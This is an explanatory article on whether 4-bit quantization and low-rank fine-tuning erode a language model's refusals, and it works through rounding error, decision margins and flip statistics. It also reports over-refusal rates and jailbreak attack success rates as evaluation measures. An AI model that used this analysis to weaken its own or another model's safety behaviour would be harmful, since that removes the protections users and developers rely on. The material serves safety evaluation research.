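# Do quantization, LoRA and 4-bit fine-tuning preserve a language model's safety training?

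## What is being compared: rounded weights, low-rank adapters and safety behaviour

Quantization stores a language model's weights in fewer bits by rounding each one to one of a small set of levels. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) adds a few thin matrices to a finished model and trains only those, leaving the original weights unchanged. People use both mainly to save memory. Quantization may let a model that needed a data-centre processor fit on a laptop, and LoRA may let a single graphics card retrain a model that would otherwise need a cluster.

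Developers train chat models to decline harmful requests, express suitable confidence and treat people fairly. They normally test this behaviour on the original model, but people often run a modified copy. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, notes that the chat models on phones and laptops are usually 4-bit copies, that third parties often make them with a single command, and that people usually check only capability afterwards. Published findings conflict on whether the safety behaviour survives.

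### Weights, logits and bf16

A language model is mostly a chain of matrix multiplications. The entries of the matrices are its weights, and a typical model has billions of them. The model receives text as tokens (words or pieces of words), and each layer transforms the numbers produced by the layer before it. The final output is a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A fixed formula turns the logits into probabilities, and under greedy decoding the model emits the token with the highest logit. Refusals are produced the same way as any other output. If "I" (as in "I can't help with that") has a higher logit than "Sure", the reply starts as a refusal. Whatever the model learned from safety training is stored in the same weights as its grammar and arithmetic, so there is no separate safety component that a compression tool could leave untouched.

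Most open models come in bf16, a 16-bit number format that *Hidden Reliability Risks in Large Language Models* (2026) describes as their standard training precision. One bit holds the sign, eight hold a power of two and seven hold the fraction. Another 16-bit format, fp16, is more precise but covers a narrower range. Studies of quantization treat either format as "full precision" and measure changes against it. Sixteen bits are two bytes, so a model with eight billion weights takes about 16 gigabytes.

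### How a 4-bit quantizer works

Four bits can encode sixteen different values. A typical quantizer takes a group of neighbouring weights, commonly 32 or 64, and stores two numbers for the whole group: a scale s and a minimum m. It stores each weight as an integer code q between 0 and 15. When the model runs, the software recovers an approximate weight as s·q + m. *Which Quantization Should I Use?* (Kurt, 2026) gives this formula for one of the older 4-bit formats. The scale s is also the step size, the distance between two neighbouring levels. If s equals the range of the group divided by 15, the sixteen levels span the group exactly. The rounding error, which is the rounded weight minus the original weight, is then at most half a step in either direction.

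Suppose the 64 weights of a group lie between -0.06 and 0.06. With 4 bits there are 16 levels and 15 gaps, so the step is 0.12/15 = 0.008. A weight of 0.033 falls between the levels 0.028 and 0.036, and the quantizer rounds it to 0.036, an error of +0.003. With 8 bits there are 256 levels and 255 gaps, so the step is about 0.0005 and the same weight moves by less than 0.0002. In bf16, the original format, neighbouring numbers around 0.033 are about 0.00024 apart, so the 8-bit step is about twice as coarse there and the 4-bit step more than thirty times as coarse.

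If one of the 64 weights is 0.24, the range grows to 0.30 and the 4-bit step to 0.02. The weight at 0.033 is rounded to 0.04, and its error more than doubles, to +0.007. The other 63 weights are limited to the seven levels from -0.06 to 0.06, while the eight levels between 0.06 and 0.24 are unused. Kurt uses the standard approximation that errors are spread evenly over one step, which gives them a variance of the squared step divided by 12. Under this approximation, each additional bit cuts the variance to about a quarter, and the outlier in the example multiplies it by 6.25.

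Quantizers therefore work in small groups, so that an outlier degrades only the levels of its own group (Dettmers, Pagnoni and colleagues, 2023, *QLoRA*). This takes more storage, since every group needs its own scale. In the 4-bit format that Kaya mainly tested, with groups of 64, the scales and minima add half a bit per weight, for a total of 4.50 bits. Halving the group size raises the total to 5.00 bits.

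### Methods and formats

Readers can tell little from the label "4-bit" about how a copy was made. Some common names refer to methods of choosing the codes, others refer to number formats that set the available levels, and GGUF is a file type.

Round-to-nearest, the simplest method, moves every weight to the closest level, as in the example above, and needs no data. GPTQ and AWQ both first run a few hundred passages of sample text, called calibration data, through the model. *Activation Sensitivity as a Unifying Principle for Post-Training Quantization* (Xu, 2026) compares the two. GPTQ rounds a matrix column by column, adjusting the remaining columns after each step to compensate for the error. AWQ finds the input channels with the largest activations (the intermediate numbers that flow between layers) and scales up the matching weights before rounding, which reduces their rounding error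 but increases the error in other weights. Both methods are designed to keep each layer's output on the calibration text close to the original. Neither has a term for refusals, so a change that matters greatly for safety counts no more than any other change of the same size.

People who run models locally usually choose a GGUF file for llama.cpp, a community-built engine that runs models on ordinary processors and small graphics cards. Its "k-quants" divide the weights into super-blocks of 256 and give the smaller groups inside them their own scales and minima. Q4_K_M is the best known, and llama.cpp's README, in the copy that Debian distributes, uses it as the worked example of 4-bit quantization. Its average number of bits per weight depends on the model, because the format keeps selected parts at higher precision. Kurt puts the average at about 4.5, documentation hosted by Mintlify at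 4.89, and Kaya at 5.00 for models of about three billion weights. AWQ and GPTQ copies are common where people want lower memory use and faster replies, according to *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026).

MXFP4 and NVFP4 are 4-bit floating-point formats with unevenly spaced levels. Before scaling, a weight can be zero or plus or minus 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 or 6 (*BATQuant*, 2026), so small weights are rounded more finely than large ones. Both formats use these levels but scale them differently. *Search Your Block Floating Point Scales!* (2026) reports that NVIDIA's Blackwell chips support both formats and that NVFP4, which has smaller blocks and a more precise scale, has lower rounding error.

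| Format | Group and scale | Bits per weight | Where it is common |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit, evenly spaced | 64 weights; scale and minimum | 8.50 | cautious local use |
| 4-bit, evenly spaced | 64 weights; scale and minimum | 4.50 | default of mlx-lm, a tool for Apple computers |
| Q4_K_M | super-blocks of 256 with smaller groups inside | about 4.5 to 5.0 | llama.cpp on laptops and desktops |
| MXFP4 | 32 weights; scale is a power of two | 4.25 | models released in 4 bits, such as gpt-oss |
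| NVFP4 | 16 weights; scale is an 8-bit float | 4.50 | recent NVIDIA chips |
| NF4 | 64 weights; levels fitted to a bell curve | about 4.13 | QLoRA fine-tuning |

Such differences can affect a model's answers. According to *Golden Ruler* (2026), a catalogue of number formats, MXFP4 and NVFP4 are not directly comparable bit for bit. In *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison* (2026), Q4_K_M copies were 0.59 percentage points more accurate than NVFP4 copies of the same nominal bit width. The gap is small, but its confidence interval (0.37 to 0.81) excludes zero. A finding about "4-bit quantization" is therefore always about particular builds, meaning quantized copies each made by one method with one setting.

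### Low-rank adapters

Full fine-tuning can change every weight, and for a 65-billion-weight model in 16 bits it takes more than 780 gigabytes of memory, according to Dettmers and colleagues. Parameter-efficient fine-tuning (PEFT) methods freeze the model and train a small number of parameters instead, typically less than one percent of the total, according to *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues, 2026). LoRA is the most relevant PEFT method here.

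LoRA replaces a weight matrix W with

W + (α/r)·BA

where W stays frozen and training adjusts only B and A. If W has 4096 rows and 4096 columns and the rank r is 16, then B is 4096 by 16 and A is 16 by 4096. Together they hold 2 × 4096 × 16 = 131,072 numbers, against 16.8 million in W, a ratio of 1 to 128. The constant α, which the user picks, sets how strongly the adapter counts. Users also decide which matrices receive one. Early practice was to adapt only two of the attention matrices, but Dettmers and colleagues had to put adapters on all the linear layers to match full fine-tuning.

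LoRA trains far fewer parameters than full fine-tuning, but its update can still change the model substantially. The product BA is a 4096 by 4096 matrix that can alter every entry of W. A rank of 16 means the adapter can respond to at most 16 independent directions in its input and write to at most 16 in its output, but it doesn't limit the size of the change along those directions. If refusal depends on only a few directions, a rank of 16 is more than enough to disturb it.

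### Four cases that are easy to confuse

Post-training quantization (PTQ) rounds a finished model's weights without further training. For example, Red Hat made a 4-bit copy of Kimi K2, a large open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, that uses about 75 percent less memory according to its model card, *Kimi-K2-Instruct-quantized.w4a16* (2025). If such a copy refuses less than the original under the same test conditions, the rounding error is responsible, because nothing else about the model has changed.

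Ordinary LoRA trains a 16-bit adapter on a 16-bit model, with no low-bit rounding. Vishnubhotla and colleagues trained their adapters this way, in bf16. A loss of safety in this setup comes from the training data and the update, and the natural comparison is full fine-tuning on the same data. Such results are not evidence about 4-bit storage.

QLoRA trains a low-rank adapter on a 4-bit model. It stores the model's frozen weights as 4-bit codes, expands them to bf16 for each multiplication, and updates only the 16-bit adapter. The finished model therefore differs from the original in both its rounding error and its adapter. If it is less safe, comparing it only with the original can't show which difference is responsible. Separating the two effects also requires testing the rounded model without an adapter and the 16-bit model with the same adapter training.

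Training can also run in low precision. In quantization-aware training (QAT), the forward pass, in which the model computes its output, uses rounded weights so that the model learns to work with them. Kharinaev, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Impact of Quantization Methods on the Safety and Reliability*, considered this computationally infeasible for large models, but that has changed. OpenAI post-trained its open models with most of their weights in MXFP4, according to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), and *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025) uses 4-bit arithmetic in pretraining, the first stage of training. DeepSeek-V4 ships with 4-bit floating-point weights in its expert layers, according to LMSYS's *DeepSeek-V4 on Day 0* (2026). In the Hugging Face thread *BF16 when?*, users asked for a 16-bit release of Moonshot's newer Kimi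 K3, and others replied that there was none. One of them quoted the technical report, according to which QAT began at the supervised fine-tuning stage.

If a model like Kimi K3 was safety-trained on rounded weights, there is no full-precision original whose refusals the rounding could have damaged. Nearly all the safety experiments test models that were rounded after training, so their results may not apply to models trained for 4 bits.

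### Safety training and how its results are measured

A model that has only been pretrained continues whatever text it is given, and it continues a harmful request as readily as a harmless one. Developers change this in stages, starting with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example replies, including some refusals. Preference training then uses pairs of replies to the same prompt, with the better reply labelled. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the model directly on these pairs. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) first trains a separate reward model to predict the preferences, then trains the chat model to score well on it.

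To test the modified model, researchers send it a fixed set of prompts and count how often it refuses or complies. The refusal rate is the share of harmful requests that the model declines. The attack success rate is the share of harmful or adversarial requests that it fulfils. An adversarial request, or "jailbreak", is worded to get past the safety training. Both rates depend heavily on the prompts. In *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026), the same unquantized Gemma model has an attack success rate of 5.4 percent on one set of harmful requests and 9.3 percent on another. Absolute rates from different studies are therefore hard to compare, and it is more useful to look at how much a model's rate changes from that of the original model.

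Over-refusal is the refusal of a harmless request. It must be measured too, because a model that refused everything would score perfectly on the other two rates. The usual test is XSTest, whose 250 safe prompts resemble unsafe ones. Over-refusal is common even before rounding. Kaya found that full-precision Qwen2.5-3B wholly or partly refused 26 percent of these safe prompts.

Searching replies for phrases such as "I can't" is an easy way to count refusals, but it also counts replies that apologise and then comply. Most studies now use a judge, a second model that reads the request and the reply and assigns a label. Kharinaev and colleagues found that their judge agreed with human raters 92 percent of the time. In Kaya's study, the judge agreed with the human labels on 78 to 90 percent of replies, depending on the model. When Qwen2.5-3B was tested with each reply forced to begin compliantly,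 the judge labelled 21.1 percent of replies harmful, compared with 38.3 percent under the human labels. Many of those replies hit a length limit just as they began to comply, and the judge tended to label a reply harmful only if the harmful content had already appeared. Kaya assigned all the human labels alone, so the human figure isn't a definitive measure either.

Judges can also measure different things under similar names. Llama Guard, a widely used judge from Meta, labels a reply as safe or unsafe, while the SORRY-Bench test's own judge labels it as fulfilling the request or refusing. Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that these labels don't always correspond, because a reply can engage with a harmful request and still contain nothing dangerous. They also fine-tuned models on multiple-choice questions until some of them answered every prompt, including safety prompts, with a single letter.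 Llama Guard marked many of those replies as unsafe. Compression can also break a model's language, so a rise in "unsafe" replies may be a sign of incoherence, which can be checked only by reading the replies.

### The rival answers

Researchers hold three positions on how rounding affects safety. Prasad and Pal (2026), in *The Joint Effect of Quantization and Sampling Temperature on LLM Safety Alignment*, hold that ordinary quantization is usually neutral. In seven of nine models, the 4-bit AWQ copy had the same or a lower attack success rate, and clear damage was concentrated in the weakest models. Kadadekar holds that rounding can remove refusals without the usual quality checks detecting it, and counts nine such cases among 45 quantized copies, with refusal rates down by 12 to 68 percentage points. Kaya argues that the effect depends on the particular build, because each has its own rounding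 error, so two 4-bit copies of the same model can behave differently. Researchers also disagree about low-rank adapters. Some expect safety training to remain largely intact when an update trains under one percent of the parameters, while others expect even low-rank fine-tuning on harmless data to weaken it. Vishnubhotla and colleagues cite several studies in which harmless data did weaken safety, but in their own experiments on tasks with checkable answers, only the smallest model, Llama-3.2-1B, became more harmful on average, and the two 8-billion-weight models ended about where they had started.

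## How a rounding error changes a model's answer

Rounding can turn a refusal into compliance only by changing the logits of refusing tokens relative to those of complying tokens. Simple arithmetic connects the error in a single weight to this change. It also explains seemingly contradictory findings, such as a 4-bit copy that changes several percent of its decisions while its average score stays the same.

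### From one weight to a layer's output

The variance given earlier for errors spread evenly over one step, the squared step divided by 12, is the average of the squared error e² over a step of size s:

(1/s) ∫ e² de = s²/12

with the integral running from −s/2 to +s/2. For the earlier 4-bit example with a step of 0.008, the typical error is 0.008/√12, or about 0.0023.

A layer multiplies its input x by a weight matrix W. Rounding replaces W with W + E, where E holds all the rounding errors, and the layer now computes

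(W + E)x = Wx + Ex

Each number in the output is off by one row of E multiplied by x. Suppose the row has 4096 entries, the inputs are about 1 in size, and the signs of the errors are unrelated to the inputs. The 4096 products then mostly cancel, and their sum is typically √4096 × 0.0023, or about 0.15. If the weights are typically 0.02 in size, the correct output is about √4096 × 0.02 = 1.28. The 4-bit layer's output is therefore off by roughly 12 percent. By the same calculation, an 8-bit layer's output is off by under 1 percent.

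*Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) studies rounding of the intermediate results that a model stores for earlier tokens. It replaces the individual rounding errors with Gaussian noise, because a sum of thousands of them roughly follows a bell curve.

### From a layer's output to a margin

Let the margin m be the logit of the refusing token minus the logit of its strongest complying rival. The model refuses while m is positive. Let G be the gradient of the margin, a matrix that gives, for every weight, how fast m rises as that weight rises. For small errors,

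m(W + E) ≈ m(W) + ⟨G, E⟩

where ⟨G, E⟩ means that one multiplies each error by the matching entry of G and adds up the products. In a model with many layers, every matrix contributes such a term and the terms add.

The gradient for one weight is the weight's input multiplied by the sensitivity of the margin to the output that the weight feeds. Xu derives the same form for the effect of an error on a single token's loss. A large error has almost no effect if the weight's input is near zero, while a small error can matter if the input is large and the margin depends strongly on the output.

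The formula is linear in the rounding error E. If a model refuses with a margin of 1.0 and E changes the margin by −0.6, the rounded copy still refuses, with a margin of 0.4. Doubling the error would lower the margin to −0.2, and the model would comply. An error of −E, which is the same size as E, would raise the margin to 1.6. Kaya built copies with reversed and scaled errors to test whether refusals behave this way.

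The size of ⟨G, E⟩ depends on whether the errors line up with the gradient. Suppose a million weights all matter equally to the margin. If their errors have random signs, the total has a typical size of 1000 × s/√12, or about 290 steps' worth of a single weight's effect. If instead 50.1 percent of the errors push the margin down and 49.9 percent push it up, the imbalance has a larger effect. The average size of an error is s/4, so the imbalance adds 1,000,000 × 0.002 × s/4, or 500 steps' worth, even though nobody would notice it by inspecting the weights.

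The first-order formula holds only for small changes. *Gradient-Guided Hardware-Native MIXFP4* (2026) describes a method that chooses between two 4-bit roundings for each small tile of a weight matrix, using the gradient to predict the effect of each switch. Where an effect was large enough to measure, the gradient usually predicted its sign correctly. When the method switched up to 100 tiles at once, the actual effect on held-out text was 74 to 84 percent of the predicted effect. With more tiles, the prediction failed because the switches interacted. A full 4-bit rounding changes nearly every weight in the model, so the formula is a guide to the direction of the change but doesn't reliably predict its exact size.

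### When the margin changes sign

*Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026) states as a proposition that the top token changes if and only if some competitor's score rises, relative to the top token's, by more than the original gap between them. With only two candidates, a refusal flips when its margin over the alternative falls by more than the original margin, m.

We can't know how much rounding will change the margin on a given prompt without running the rounded model, but we can treat the change as random. If it is Gaussian with mean zero and standard deviation σ, the chance that the answer flips is Φ(−m/σ), where m is the margin before rounding and Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve below x.

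| Original margin | Chance of a flip | Chance if the error doubles |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5σ | 30.9% | 40.1% |
| 1σ | 15.9% | 30.9% |
| 2σ | 2.3% | 15.9% |
| 3σ | 0.13% | 6.7% |

A tie flips half the time, whatever the size of the error. Doubling the error raises the chance of a flip proportionally more when the margin is wider. The chance rises about fiftyfold at a margin of 3σ and by less than a third at 0.5σ.

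The Gaussian curve fits some data well. *Quantizing Diffusion LLMs under Parallel Decoding* (2026) tested it on about 100,000 token choices in each of two models, LLaDA and Dream, which fill in several tokens at a time. With one fitted scale per model, the curve differed from the observed flip rate by an average of 0.1 percentage points in LLaDA and 0.8 in Dream. Among near-ties, 47 percent of choices flipped in LLaDA and 51 percent in Dream. The test used 4-bit weights and activations and school mathematics text, so it doesn't show that refusals follow the same curve.

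Shewale, Kumar and Yadav (2026) ran a more demanding test in *The Vulnerability Window*. They quantized reward models of the kind used in RLHF. A reward model prefers whichever of two replies to a prompt has the higher score, so the margin is the difference between the scores. Shewale et al. measured σ directly by comparing the margins before and after quantization, without fitting it to the flips. Across 30 combinations of model and 4-bit quantizer, between 88.9 and 100 percent of the flips were in pairs whose original margin was below 2σ. The Gaussian rule would put 98 percent of flips there if margins were spread evenly around zero.

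The rule predicted the number of flips less accurately. It overestimated the total in all 30 combinations, typically by 20 to 45 percent, and Shewale and colleagues do not explain why. They also tested chat models acting as judges, which choose between two replies by answering "A" or "B". For these judges, the margin is the difference between two token logits, and the rule underestimated the flips in two of six cases. The worst case was Qwen2.5-3B with round-to-nearest 4-bit weights, where the rule predicted flips in 23.6 percent of comparisons but 37.6 percent flipped. Decisions with margins of 3σ to 5σ flipped, which should almost never happen under Gaussian noise.

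The failure matters for safety because a refusal is also a choice between token logits. A refusing chat model is therefore more like a judge than like a reward model, which outputs a single number. A wide margin between logits makes a flip less likely but doesn't rule it out. *Bits or permutations?* (2026) reports similar evidence from a different kind of flip, in which a model changes its answer when someone reorders the options of a multiple-choice question. In 16 bits, a 0.6-billion-parameter model never changed its answer on the questions where its margin was widest. With 4-bit weights, it changed its answer on the same questions for 51 percent of pairs of orderings. A 1.7-billion-parameter model changed its answer for 17 percent.

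Small models flip more often partly because more of their decisions are close. In the Qwen3 family of reward models, the share of comparisons with margins below 2σ fell from 24.9 percent at 0.6 billion parameters to 7.0 percent at 8 billion. The noise also shrank, from 0.34 to 0.10 of the spread of each model's margins.

If rounding mostly changes the model's choice of token when another token was close behind, the rounded model should tend to make the same mistakes as the original, but more often. *Flat Score, Amplified Failures* (2026) tested this on agents, which are models that act by calling software tools. Gemma-4 sometimes invented plausible names for tools that did not exist. The 4-bit version did so more often, but nearly all the names were ones the original had also invented. The distributions of invented names before and after rounding had a correlation of 0.97, and only 0.18 percent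 of the failures were new. By analogy, rounding should mainly break refusals that the model was already close to not giving.

However, some inputs tend to get more noise than others across different quantization methods. In *Why Do Some Inputs Break Low-Bit LLM Quantization?*, Chang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared 50 pairs of 3- and 4-bit methods and found that the sizes of their errors on individual texts had an average correlation of 0.82. So σ differs from prompt to prompt, which is one plausible reason why a single σ can miss so many flips at wide margins.

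### Churn and net shift

Counting changed answers became a common way to assess compressed language models after *Accuracy Is Not All You Need* (Dutta et al., 2024). According to *Sirius-Tiamat* (Khan and Tiwari, 2026), that paper introduced the term "flips" for answers that change even though overall accuracy does not. It tested six quantization schemes as well as methods that delete weights or layers, according to *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (Felicio, 2026). Since at least 2016, machine learning researchers have used a similar term, "churn", for predictions that change when someone retrains a classifier.

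A short derivation shows why churn and the overall rate can behave so differently. Let Δ be the change in a prompt's margin. Let ρ be the density of margins at zero, meaning the share of prompts per unit of margin in the region where refusing and complying are nearly tied. Suppose this density is roughly constant over the distances that rounding moves a margin. A downward move of size |Δ| then carries a share ρ|Δ| of prompts from refusal to compliance, and an upward move carries ρ|Δ| the other way. Averaged over prompts,

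churn = ρ × (mean of |Δ|)

change in refusal rate = ρ × (mean of Δ)

Churn counts every move near the boundary regardless of direction. In the refusal rate, upward and downward moves cancel.

If 1000 prompts have ρ = 0.1, about 100 of them have margins between −0.5 and 0.5. If the margin changes are Gaussian with mean zero and σ = 0.5, the mean of |Δ| is 0.40 and churn is 4 percent. About 20 prompts move from refusal to compliance and about 20 move the other way, so the refusal rate is unchanged. If the quantizer also lowers every margin by 0.1, churn rises only to 4.1 percent, but about 25 prompts now move to compliance and 15 to refusal, so the refusal rate falls by one percentage point. A split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 15 percent of the time if each flip were equally likely to go either way, so a study with 1000 prompts could easily miss a real loss of this size.

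Rounding can also change a real model's decisions while barely changing its accuracy. A Llama-3.2-1B reward model stored in NF4 reversed 119 of its 2985 preferences, or 3.99 percent. Sixty of those reversals made a correct decision wrong and 59 made a wrong decision correct, so accuracy fell only from 88.41 to 88.38 percent.

Kaya found the same with harmful requests, using 8-bit copies of three chat models and forcing the first eight tokens of each reply to be compliant. The judge's label changed for 9.6, 10.1 and 3.0 percent of the prompts, but the share of harmful replies changed by only +0.7, −1.2 and −1.2 percentage points, none statistically distinguishable from zero. For the second model, 57 of the 562 labels changed. If each of those had been equally likely to change in either direction, the share of harmful replies would typically have moved by about 1.3 points, so a shift of 1.2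 points is consistent with chance.

An 8-bit copy can change that many labels because a reply is made of many token choices, each of which depends on the tokens before it. One early change can therefore alter everything after it. If each token had a 2 percent chance of flipping, only about 8 percent of 128-token replies would come out unchanged. Kaya's 8-bit copies reproduced 8, 35 and 7 percent of replies exactly. Rerunning the same 16-bit weights gave identical text every time in the two models where Kaya reports this check, so the software didn't cause the differences.

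Flips do not always cancel, even when the noise has zero mean, because a model that is usually right has far more correct decisions that can flip than wrong ones. The 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 reward model was right on 87.5 percent of pairs before quantization. Under NF4, 133 correct decisions became wrong and 71 wrong ones became correct, although a wrong decision was almost four times as likely to flip as a correct one (19 percent against 5). In the derivation, this corresponds to a density of margins that rises toward the correct side. If it rises with slope ρ₁, zero-mean noise adds a net loss of ρ₁σ²/2. This loss depends on the square of the error, so halving the error cuts it to a quarter and reversing the error's sign leaves it unchanged. Any change in accuracy that comes from a nonzero mean error would reverse with the sign.

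The net shift in one direction can also be large. Shewale and colleagues gave reward models pairs of mathematical solutions, one correct and one wrong but persuasive. Round-to-nearest 4-bit quantization made every model below 8 billion parameters easier to fool, with 146 harmful flips and 54 helpful ones. Under NF4, a second family of models had more helpful flips than harmful ones.

Felicio's measurements suggest that the signed mean is usually close to zero for ordinary text. Across 372 compressed models, the median share of narrow margins that moved down was 50.4 percent. That figure covers all kinds of token choices, and refusals may not behave like a random sample of them. The rounding error E is the same for every prompt. If the gradients of the prompts' refusal margins point in similar directions, as they would if refusal depended on a few directions inside the network, E would push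 most of those margins the same way.

### Why likelihood checks miss changed decisions

People who quantize models often check how well the copy predicts text, using perplexity, likelihood or Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For each token, KL divergence compares the original probabilities p with the new probabilities q by averaging log(p/q) under p. It is never negative, and it is zero when nothing has changed. An unmodified model therefore sits at the bottom of a valley, where the slope is zero, and the first term that can contribute is quadratic:

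KL ≈ ½ δᵀFδ

Here δ is the vector of all the weight errors, and F, the Fisher information, measures how sensitive the model's probabilities are to each combination of weight changes.

When there are only two possible tokens, the formula becomes ½p(1−p)Δ², where Δ is again the change in margin. If the original margin is 0.5, the preferred token has a probability of 0.62. Moving the margin by 0.4 gives a KL of 0.019 nats (units based on natural logarithms), and moving it by 0.2 gives 0.0047. The smaller move has a quarter of the KL but flips half as many of the choices with narrow margins. A quantizer that cut KL by 99 percent would still leave a tenth of the flips.

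Each of the common measurements is in effect a different average of the same margin changes:

| Measurement | Depends on | If the error is half as large | If the error is reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in refusal rate | mean of Δ | half | opposite sign |
| Churn | mean of \|Δ\| | half | unchanged |
| KL divergence | mean of Δ² | a quarter | unchanged |

The table applies when errors are small and the density of margins is flat near zero. KL discards the sign of a change, so it can't be used to tell whether a copy refuses more or less than the original, however precisely it is measured. Averaging over tokens can also make a large change at one token look small. If a 200-token reply has a KL of 0.5 nats at its first token and zero at the rest, its average KL is 0.0025 nats. In Kaya's 8-bit copies, the likelihood of reference text changed by at most 0.002 nats per token, yet up to a tenth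 of the labels changed.

Lu and Ni (2026), in *How Far Does Second-Order Linear Response Predict Quantization Mismatch?*, tested the square law by adding different fractions of the rounding error to a model's weights. In Qwen3-8B, KL followed the square law closely from one eighth of the error up to all of it, and the ratio of measured to predicted KL changed only by a factor of 0.99 to 1.05. In the 4-bit version of OLMo-2-7B, KL departed from the square law as the error grew, and a fourth-power term accounted for 22 percent of KL with the full error added.

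The prediction failed for two larger models. The simplest version of the formula assumes that the signs of a matrix's rounding errors are unrelated to the gradient. In 4-bit Qwen3-32B, that assumption failed for one matrix in the last layer. Rounding that matrix alone gave a KL of 196 nats per passage, about as much as rounding the whole model, while rounding everything else gave 27. Two of the matrix's 25,600 input columns accounted for nearly all of the excess. When Lu and Ni rounded the matrix's weights up or down at random, the errors were no longer correlated with the gradient. This is the small imbalance of signs from the earlier calculation, occurring in a real model. Neither the errors nor the weights looked unusual when examined separately.

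The other exception was Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through a few of its many sub-networks. The choice of sub-networks is discrete, so a small error can flip it. In the 8-bit version, KL grew only as the 0.63 power of the error, so adding a quarter of the error still produced about 42 percent of the full KL, compared with 6 percent under the square law. For such a model, the KL formula is least accurate for the smallest errors, where it should be most accurate.

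### Converting a divergence into changed tokens

To find how many changed decisions a reported KL value implies, Felicio compared 802 compressed or perturbed copies of 19 open models with their originals. The copies came from nine families of methods, including round-to-nearest, GPTQ, AWQ, deleting weights or layers, and adding random noise. Felicio ran each copy and its original on the same text, drawn from five collections, and recorded at each position whether their top tokens differed.

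Total variation was the best predictor of how many top tokens change, or flip. It is the amount of probability that moves from some tokens to others, calculated as half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities. The number of flips per unit of total variation had a median of 1.05, and 95 percent of the copies fell between 0.89 and 1.29. So if 5 percent of the probability moves, about 5 percent of the top tokens change.

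The near-equality follows from the margin argument when only two tokens compete. The original model's top token leads by a margin g, which can't be negative, so only downward moves can flip it, and the flip rate is ρ × (mean of |Δ|)/2. The amount of probability that shifts between the tokens at each position is p(1−p)|Δ|, where p is the top token's probability. Since p(1−p) is also the rate at which p rises with g, adding it up over all margins gives the full rise in p from ½ to 1, which is ½. The average total variation is therefore also ρ × (mean of |Δ|)/2. Real vocabularies have more than two tokens, and larger margins are less common, but Felicio found that these departures push the ratio in opposite directions and largely offset each other.

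KL has no such constant. Within one model and one collection of text, flips followed the square root of KL almost regardless of the compression method, but the multiplier ranged from 0.130 to 0.565 across models and texts. Most of the variation comes from averaging KL before taking the root. Suppose every token in one text has a KL of 0.01, while in another text 4 percent of tokens have a KL of 0.25 and the rest have zero. Both average 0.01. The average of the square roots, which is closer to what determines flips, is 0.1 in the first text and 0.02 in the second. School mathematics resembles the second text because most of its tokens are nearly certain. Felicio compared pairs of copies from different models and texts whose flip rates differed by at least 10 percent. KL ranked 11 percent of these pairs wrongly, and total variation ranked 1 percent wrongly.

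Because flips scale roughly with the square root of KL, a method that lowers KL lowers flips by a smaller proportion. In the Gemma-3 models that Felicio tested, quantization-aware training reduced KL to between 29 and 57 percent of the ordinary-rounding level, but flips only to between 55 and 77 percent.

Flips grew with the square root of KL up to about 0.25 nats. That range covers most 4-bit copies, whose median KL was 0.108 nats, though some reached 0.75. The relation broke down at 2 bits, where KL was 8 to 18 nats and 94 to 100 percent of top tokens changed, because flips can't keep growing with the error once nearly every decision has flipped. Zhou, Cao and colleagues argue in *From Signal Degradation to Computation Collapse* that damage at very low precision is also of a different kind. They distinguish a milder failure, in which the network's computations stay intact but lose precision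 as errors accumulate, from a collapse in which the computation itself breaks down. Findings about refusals in 2-bit models are therefore weak evidence about 4-bit ones.

Total variation does not always match the flip rate. The two stayed close when Felicio tested computer code, but the ratio between them fell to 0.91 for one new model, Mistral-Nemo. Khan and Tiwari tested total variation on a 421-million-parameter model that picks one of several named options. The ratio was 0.92 for rounding on familiar kinds of question, but total variation did not track flips when they deleted layers, and the ratio rose to 1.75 on unfamiliar questions.

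Neither KL nor flip rate shows which decisions changed, and this is their more serious limit for safety. In one of Felicio's comparisons, two ways of deleting weights from Gemma-3-4B produced the same KL on mathematics problems and nearly the same flip rate, but one lowered accuracy by 33.3 points while the other raised it by 4.8. Safety evaluations have the same problem because a changed synonym and a changed refusal each count as one flip.

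### Whether rounding shrinks margins

The Gaussian account treats rounding as noise added to otherwise unchanged margins. Wu, Dhiman and Koshiyama (2026) dispute this in *Which Decisions Low-Bit Quantization Breaks, and How to Predict Them*. According to Kaya, they studied sixteen models and found that quantization shrinks decision margins instead of adding random noise, and that it affects some kinds of decision more than others. Khan and Tiwari describe the proposed shrinkage as roughly linear.

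Proportional shrinkage makes decisions easier for noise to flip, though it can't flip one by itself because multiplying a margin by 0.8 doesn't change its sign. A margin of 2σ becomes 1.6σ, and the chance of a flip rises from 2.3 to 5.5 percent. An offset instead lowers every margin by the same amount. If it applies to the margin between refusing and complying, it pushes all prompts towards compliance and directly lowers the refusal rate.

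The evidence on which of these happens is mixed. *HiFA4* (2026) tested 4-bit attention, the part of a model that combines information from different tokens. On questions that the original and both 4-bit versions answered correctly, the simpler 4-bit version had noticeably narrower margins than the original. Shewale and colleagues also saw margins contract in reward models, but accounting for this did not help them predict flips on new data. Khan and Tiwari looked for linear shrinkage in their decision model and found an offset instead. Felicio found an even split between upward and downward moves, but only for narrow margins, which proportional shrinkage would barely change, so this result doesn't settle the matter. Wu and colleagues may well be right about the models they studied, but the other results do not support linear shrinkage as a general law.

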